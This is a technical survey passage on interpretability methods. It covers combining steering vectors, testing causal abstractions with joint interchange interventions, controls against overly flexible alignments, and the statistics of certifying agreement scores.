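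The simplest way to steer several traits is to add their vectors, which *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) calls naive. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why this can go wrong in Llama-3.2-3B. Some vectors were up to 2.8 times as long as others, so they dominated the sum. The vectors also weren't perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert" and 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic". If every vector is scaled to length 1, a perpendicular pair has a sum of length 1.41, compared with 1.05 for the first of these pairs and 1.71 for the second. The same nominal strength can therefore move the activation by very different amounts.

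Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make a model warmer and less sycophantic. The table gives its scores for both traits:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by adding the vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with separated coordinates | 51.5 | 42.0–43.0 |

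Adding both vectors left the model much less warm than before, but nearly all of the drop was a side effect of the sycophancy vector. On its own, that vector lowered the warmth score by 35.0, while the other raised it by 4.5. Together, these separate effects predict a joint score of 31.0, close to the observed 30.0. The interaction was larger for sycophancy, where the separate effects predict a score of 45.5 and the observed joint score was 51.5.

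Ogasawara and colleagues recovered some of the warmth by giving each trait its own coordinate. By their formulas, adding to one of these coordinates still adds the original steering vector, so the improvement in the additive version probably comes from using different steering strengths. Their other version sets each coordinate to a target value, which is closer to a swap.

Steering can also affect traits that nobody meant to change. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports this effect in SEDD, a language model that writes by repeatedly refining a noisy draft. Steering its sentiment through 50 features at once raised a classifier's formality score from 57.7% to 94.5%. With 20 features, the side effects were modest.

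Steering can also make the generated text worse. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the topic was 44.0 with steering, and 78.6 and 82.4 with two kinds of prompt. These trials appear to use one vector at a time, so fluency can fall even without a joint change. Ghasemi and colleagues limited this problem for the methods they compared with their own by choosing the largest strength at which the text stayed coherent.

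Joint steering sometimes works. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) changed the language of a model's answers and made them shorter by adding a steering vector for each change at the layer where that vector worked best on its own. The vectors were nearly perpendicular, and pairs of changes worked in four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Making three changes at once only partly worked. Even successful combinations could produce flawed text. One German answer that the researchers list as an example contains two grammatical errors in the phrase "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit".

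### When the unnatural combination is the point

Unnatural combinations can also be necessary to tell two causal models apart. Suppose a network has to name the continent that France is in. It might read a stored continent, or it might ignore that and look up the answer from the country. Both causal models give the right answer for all 100 natural country-continent pairs, but if we set the country to France and the continent to Asia, the first predicts "Asia" and the second predicts "Europe". The definition of causal abstraction requires a causal model to predict the network's output correctly for this pair too.

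This is a good defence as long as only the combination is unnatural. A causal model has a rule for France in Asia, but no rule for an activation far outside the natural range or for a neuron that no input activates. Experimenters should therefore keep each value as ordinary as they can. Swapping in values from real inputs does this better than steering at high strength or enlarging the circles tenfold, as in the months experiment.

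A failure can be interpreted in two ways even when the values are ordinary. In the constructed AND network, the joint swap failed in a state that no ordinary input produces. The causal model was right about every ordinary input but wrong about the effect of editing a and b together. This is a serious fault if the aim is to control the network through those two variables, but a minor one if the aim is only to predict its normal answers.

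### Telling a wrong causal model from a broken activation

When a joint swap fails, several further tests can help to find the cause:

| Test | If the causal model or alignment is wrong | If the activation is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Joint swaps that produce a natural combination | Many also fail | Most succeed |
| Pattern of the wrong answers | They follow another causal model | They are scattered or incoherent |
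| Answers that should stay the same | Most stay the same | Many change |
| Moving the rest of the activation closer to natural ones | The error remains | The error disappears |

For the first test, we could take Japan from one source and Asia from a prompt about Korea, so that the two values come from different inputs but belong together. If this swap fails as often as the one that pairs France with Asia, the unnatural combination isn't causing the failures. The second test needs a rival causal model, such as the one that predicts "Europe". The third can use RAVEL's questions about other attributes. If the model still answers correctly when asked for France's capital after the swap, it is probably working normally.

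These tests can give conflicting results. In the AND network, a = 0 and b = 0 is a natural combination, so its failure suggests that the causal model is wrong. But setting the leftover value c to 0 makes the activation natural and removes the error, which suggests that the activation was broken. Both explanations are correct, because the causal model leaves out c, and c also made the activation unnatural. Restoring the leftover parts one at a time helps show which of them matter.

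A successful swap needs checking too, since it may have used a dormant pathway. The experimenter can compare its effect with that of swapping the whole vector, and look for neurons that become active only after the swap. Grant and colleagues also propose a direct test of whether the swapped activation's departure from natural ones matters. They find the natural activations closest to the swapped one, fit the main directions in which those vary, and isolate the part of the swapped activation that lies outside those directions. They then add this part to many natural activations. If the network's outputs stay the same, the departure is probably harmless, although it could still matter in a context the test did not include.

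For France in Asia, the nearest natural activations would have a different country or continent, so the isolated part might include the combination we want to test. Applying the test to each variable's subspace separately would avoid this, but it would check only that each value is ordinary. We would still need the tests in the table to check how the later layers respond to the combination.

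## How much a high agreement score proves

Even if every swap left the network in a natural state, a high IIA could still be misleading. The alignment itself might compute the answer, the causal model might hold only for some inputs, or the researchers might have run too few tests or chosen them after looking at the results.

### When the alignment supplies the answer

DAS looks for a rotation that translates between activations and variables, but the definition of causal abstraction allows other translations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* replaces the rotation with an arbitrary invertible function. It proves that almost any network then perfectly matches almost any causal model of its task, whether variables are swapped one at a time or together.

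The proof makes five assumptions:

- We can number the inputs one by one, as we can with all possible texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation vector that leads to it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one left over in every layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

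For example, a network that computes a AND b has four possible inputs, which we number so that (0, 0) is 1, (0, 1) is 2, (1, 0) is 3 and (1, 1) is 4. Each input produces one activation vector in some layer. We choose an alignment that maps these four vectors to (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) and (4, 4, 4). The first coordinate is the site for a, the second is the site for b, and the third is left over. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can work out a or b from it.

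We run a joint swap with (0, 0) as the base, taking a from (1, 0) and b from (0, 1). The coordinates become (3, 2, 1). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activation vector it translates back into. Input 3 has a = 1 and input 2 has b = 1, so the causal model predicts "true", and we pick a vector that makes the network output "true". There are 4³ = 64 combinations of coordinates, and real inputs produce only four of them. If we choose vectors for the other 60 in the same way, every swap succeeds.

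The alignment is now a lookup table of the causal model's answers. We would also score 100% if we filled in the table for a causal model that first checks whether a and b are equal, and then outputs "true" if they are equal and a is 1.

The full proof constructs such a table for each layer in turn and uses the leftover coordinates to record the values set earlier. It shows that a perfect alignment exists, but not that anyone could learn one from a limited number of swaps or that a learned alignment would work on new inputs.

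### Alignments in untrained networks

Experiments in the same paper suggest that such alignments are often learnable. The researchers replaced the rotation in DAS with a small invertible neural network, which they could make more flexible by adding layers. They first tried it on hierarchical equality, in a network with 16 neurons per layer. Rotations did much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but a ten-layer invertible network scored close to 100% in all three layers. IIA does not show whether the invertible network found the two equality relations in a form that a rotation cannot isolate, or computed them itself from the information about the objects that remained in the layer.

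The result for an untrained network is harder to dismiss. A network with random weights cannot do the task and hasn't been trained to compute either relation, but the most flexible alignment still scored over 80%. Random weights usually preserve the information in the input, so the alignment can compute the relations itself. This worked with just 16 neurons per layer, whereas Geiger and colleagues needed a large hidden layer to raise the score with a rotation.

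The researchers then tested Pythia language models of four sizes on sentences like the one about Mary, John and the apple. Their causal model had one variable, for whether the giver's name came first or second in the opening clause. Only the two largest models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Non-linear alignments were essentially perfect in untrained copies of all four sizes.

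In the largest model, an eight-layer alignment scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. The score for a rotation rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end of training.

The researchers measured these scores on swaps held out of training, so memorizing individual swaps cannot explain them. But IIA was low when they tested an alignment on sentences with entirely new names, so new combinations of familiar names are a weaker test than new names.

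An untrained copy of the network is a useful control. If the same search with the same settings scores about as well on the copy, the trained network's score is little evidence of what it learned. But we cannot simply subtract one score from the other. The fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters scored lower than their untrained copies, perhaps because late training had concentrated their activations in a few directions.

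Another control measures how well a method can fit an arbitrary rule. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed this for probes in 2019, and Aryaman Arora, Dan Jurafsky and Christopher Potts applied it to causal abstraction in 2024.

### Non-linear training in the shared task

The only team to enter the variable-finding track of the 2025 BlackboxNLP competition added non-linear steps to DAS. One version passed the features through tanh, a function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other also put them through a small neural network. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives these average scores over the layers of Llama-3.1, with dashes where the team submitted no result:

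| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City's country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City's language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the correct option | 77 | – | 81 |
| Carry | 54 | 53 | – |

The organisers warned that flexible methods can find variables that the model does not contain, and they called for more controls.

The danger may be smaller in this case than it looks. The organisers say the extra steps ran only during training. If the final swaps used an ordinary linear translation, the alignment could not have contained a lookup table like the one in the proof, and the extra steps would only have helped the search. The carry result is consistent with this, since a method that could compute any variable on its own should have raised that score too, but the team reported only the simpler version for the carry. Running both methods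 on an untrained Llama would be a more direct check.

### How much flexibility to allow

It makes sense to start with rotations because a layer usually begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix, so it can read a variable directly if that variable has its own subspace.

Researchers have found more complicated representations, such as days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. A rotation can still isolate a circle, because a circle lies in a plane, but it cannot isolate a variable that is 1 when two coordinates have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ. Neither coordinate alone carries any information about that variable, and swapping both also transfers everything else they represent.

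We may miss such variables if we allow only rotations, but we may find variables that are not there if we allow any invertible function. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no general rule for choosing between these risks. Researchers who used probes faced the same problem and never settled it, though some reported accuracy at several levels of complexity.

We can do the same with swaps by reporting the IIA for single neurons, rotations and increasingly deep invertible networks, in both the trained network and an untrained copy. A variable is more convincing if a rotation finds it only in the trained network than if an eight-layer invertible network finds it in both. The researchers shared this intuition but could not justify it formally. They also noted that even a rotation sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so a rotation may also supply part of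 the answer.

### Combining several causal models

A sound alignment can have a middling score. If 70% of swaps succeed, the causal model might be right about most inputs, or it might be wrong about all of them and often predict the right answer by luck. In 2020 and 2021, Geiger and his co-authors therefore looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeded, but a single failed swap was enough to exclude an input.

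Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) took a more flexible approach in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. DAS found the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and only their total by layer 11. In the layers between, every partial sum had an intermediate score, with X + Y scoring highest. The researchers concluded that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs.

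A *combined causal model* divides the inputs into groups and uses different variables for each. For instance, a model that computes X + Y + Z might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, and add Y and Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6. For larger values of X, its only variable might be the total. This last part is trivial because it doesn't specify any intermediate steps.

The groups come from the results of the swaps:

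1. For each causal model, the program swaps every pair of inputs in both directions and gives the pair a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many of the two swaps succeed.
2. It ranks the inputs by their total scores and adds them to a group one at a time, until the next input would pull the group's average below a chosen threshold.
3. It keeps the largest group that any of the causal models produces, removes those inputs, and repeats the process with the rest.
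4. Any inputs left at the end go to the trivial model.

Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs outside the trivial group the *strength* of the hypothesis. Lowering the threshold makes the hypothesis stronger but less accurate. In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones at thresholds of 90% and above, but not at 80%.

The second task was to evaluate expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". There are 64 of these, because X and Y can each be true or false, the middle word can be "and" or "or", and "not" can appear or be left out in three places. At layer 10, no single causal model covered more than about half of the inputs without a failed swap. A model whose variable was X and one whose variable was X after its optional "not" together covered 75%. Another pair covered 88%.

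A site with no influence could match the 75%. X is true in 32 of the 64 inputs, and swapping X among those inputs should change nothing, so a useless site would pass every test there. Of the other 32 inputs, 16 have the same value after the optional "not", and a useless site would pass every test within that group too. Together the two groups make up 48 of the 64 inputs, or 75%. The 88% is above this baseline, but the 80% threshold, at which every model covered all the inputs, is only slightly above it. The baseline is much lower in the addition task because each value of X occurs in only 10% of the inputs.

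The strength of a hypothesis also overstates how many swaps it covers. A variable has no value for inputs outside its group, so the base and every source must come from the same group. If two groups contain 50% and 25% of the inputs, 31% of random single swaps meet this condition, but only 14% of joint swaps with two sources do.

### Sorting inputs and predicting where swaps succeed

A list of inputs that passed does not explain what they have in common, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that looks for a rule that does.

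They treat each input as a point and link two inputs if swaps succeed in both directions. In a perfect group, every input would be linked to every other. Finding the largest perfect group is generally too slow, so their program starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn, adds inputs as long as at least 98% of the possible links are present, and keeps the largest group it finds. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either hand-labelled properties or sparse autoencoder features.

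They tested this on GPT-2 small, trained to compute "(p and q) or r" from comparisons between tokens. At one early site, DAS scored 78% for the final answer. The sorting produced one group in which "p and q" was always false and another in which it was always true. This suggests the site stores only r, which equals the answer whenever "p and q" is false.

The score fits that explanation. If the site stores only r, a swap fails when r is false in the source and "p and q" differs between source and base. With p, q and r each true half the time, this happens in 1/2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16 of cases, so IIA should be about 81%.

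Li and colleagues then made "p and q" a variable and repeated the process at an earlier site, which separated out p. They recovered the whole causal model by working backwards from the answer. They concluded that the network does not use "(p or r) and (q or r)", even though that formula always gives the same answers as that model.

One experiment on Gemma-2-2B used a causal model that relies only on position to sort prompts, each listing ten groups of linked words. Only 24% of the pairs had links. The sorting separated questions about the start and end of the list from questions about the middle, which matches what Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by inspecting each position. Swaps succeeded 90% of the time when a classifier based on position chose the inputs, and 98% of the time when the classifier used sparse autoencoder features.

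Their third test used multi-task DAS to look for a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B. IIA was only 14.3%, but the sorting produced one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. Those high scores don't show that the subspace represents language, because when both cities are English-speaking, even a subspace with no influence would score well. Counting only swaps that should change the answer, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2021, would avoid such groups.

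The method must also be extended to handle joint swaps. A link describes two inputs, but a joint swap that takes two variables from separate sources involves three. In the constructed AND network whose fault appears only in joint swaps, every pair of inputs would have a link, so the sorting would miss the fault. The 512 prompts used for Gemma would allow 134 million joint swaps of two variables, so researchers would have to work from a sample. Li and colleagues note that most of their causal models had a single variable and that interacting variables could make large groups harder to find.

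### How many tests are enough

Suppose we decide in advance to run 3,000 random swaps, and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the probability of seeing no failures would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497

To exclude a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, we need at least 2,995 tests with no failures. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in that many tests would be just under 5%. If we allow one failure, we need about 4,700 tests.

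The calculation requires independent tests. We could produce more than 3,000 swaps by pairing 60 inputs with one another, but we would learn much less from them than from 3,000 swaps that each used new inputs.

It also requires us to fix the number of tests in advance. Researchers often check their results along the way and stop when the score looks good, which gives them many chances to stop on a score that is high by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with *confidence sequences*, which are ranges updated after every test. There is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true score, so we can stop whenever we like.

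The simplest version divides the permitted 5% chance of error among all the possible stopping points. After n tests it allows an error of

δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²)

and these amounts add up to 0.05 over all n. The measured score is then within √(ln(2/δₙ)/2n) of the true one. After 1,000 tests, that is 9.5 percentage points. If we had fixed the number of tests beforehand, we could replace δₙ with 0.05, and the margin would be 4.3 points.

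A second version gives narrower ranges when the results vary little. Imagine a gambler who bets against a claim that the failure rate is m. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20, so we can reject the claim as soon as that happens. Each test multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(z − m)

where z is 1 for a failed swap and 0 for a successful one, and λ is the size of the bet. Asiaee limits λ to between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the claim is a failure rate of 10% and the gambler always bets −0.5. Each success multiplies the stake by 1.05 and each failure by 0.55, so 62 successes in a row are enough to reject the claim. The actual program has to learn how much to bet. It needed 64 tests to certify a score of at least 90% when it compared a network with itself, while the simpler version needed 889.

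Allowing early stopping means that rejecting very low failure rates takes more tests. With the same limit on bets, rejecting a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 6,000 successes in a row, twice as many as with a fixed number of tests.

### Looking for failures without biasing the score

After finding a failure, a researcher will naturally want to try more swaps like it. A plain average of all the results would then make the alignment look worse than it is. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by how likely that swap was under the original sampling plan, divided by how likely it was under the plan actually used. Some swaps must always come from the original plan so that the weights don't become too large.

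Suppose a risky kind of swap makes up 1% of the original plan. If we draw 70% of our swaps from that plan and make the other 30% all risky, the risky share rises to 30.7%. We then weight each risky swap by 0.01/0.307 ≈ 0.033 and every other swap by 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43. On average, the weighted score equals the score from the original plan.

This kind of sampling did not save time in the experiments. To certify a score of at least 90% in one comparison, random sampling typically took 1,217 tests, while a method that kept focusing on past failures took 3,800. To show that a score was below 70% in another, random sampling typically took 88 tests and the failure-focused method took 118. The true score there was about 55%, so failures were common and random sampling found them easily.

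The experiments also show that agreement depends on how many units are swapped at once, so a score is incomplete without that number. Asiaee reduced a layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and tested whether the smaller network responded to swaps as the original did. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, a typical swap changed about 26 units and agreement was 99.0%. When the chance was 50%, a typical swap changed about 128 units and agreement fell to 68.9%.

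Choosing the best of many alignments creates a further bias. If a search compares 260 alignments and we apply the zero-failure test to each, keeping the overall risk of error at 5% requires about 8,600 successful swaps per alignment instead of 3,000. Picking the best-scoring alignment first and then testing only that one on new swaps usually takes fewer swaps in total.

None of these methods can show whether a high agreement score comes from the network or from the alignment itself. If the alignment is acting as a lookup table, more tests would only measure that table's score more precisely.

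### Why rare combinations need their own tests

A low overall failure rate can hide a combination that always fails. When adding long numbers, for example, a column whose two digits add up to 9 passes any carry from its right on to its left. The digits add up to 9 in 10% of random columns. Suppose a causal model has one variable per column for whether they do, and we swap in values for four neighbouring columns, each from its own random source. All four variables will be "yes" in only 1 of 10,000 joint swaps.

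Suppose the network fails every time this happens and never otherwise. With 3,000 random joint swaps, we would have a 74% chance of never trying the combination. We could correctly conclude that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and still miss the fault. We would need about 30,000 random swaps to have a 95% chance of trying it at least once.

If we choose the sources deliberately, we can produce the combination every time. After 59 such swaps without a failure, we can exclude a failure rate above 5% for that combination with 95% confidence. To make the same claim about all 16 combinations of the four variables' values, with 95% confidence overall, we need 113 successful swaps for each, or 1,808 in total. That is fewer than the 3,000 random swaps that would probably have missed the fault.

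Sampling every combination equally often gives one that occurs once in 10,000 swaps as much influence on the average score as a common one. Researchers should report the score for each combination separately, or weight the scores by how often each combination occurs before averaging.

### What to report when several variables change

Asiaee recommends stating which inputs and swaps a score covers, giving a range instead of a single number, describing any adaptive sampling, and either correcting for the number of candidates or warning the reader. A study of several variables should include some further details:

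| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Scores | IIA for each variable alone and for each set swapped together, using the same base inputs, and whether each variable had its own source |
| Baselines | What a site with no influence and a random subspace would score on each of those sets |
| Controls | The single and joint scores from the same search on an untrained copy, and how far the swapped activations are from natural ones |
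| Inputs covered | The rule for deciding where the causal model applies, its success on new inputs, and the share of single and joint swaps it covers |
| Tests made | The number of independent tests for each combination of values, when the researchers decided to stop, and how many alignments they tried |

Single and joint swaps need separate baseline entries because a site with no influence on the output can fail every single swap and pass every joint one. This happens in hierarchical equality when each swap reverses the relations it changes, because reversing one relation changes the correct output and reversing both does not.

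It also helps to publish the failed joint swaps with the values each one combined, because failures concentrated in one combination of values may indicate that the causal model is missing a variable.
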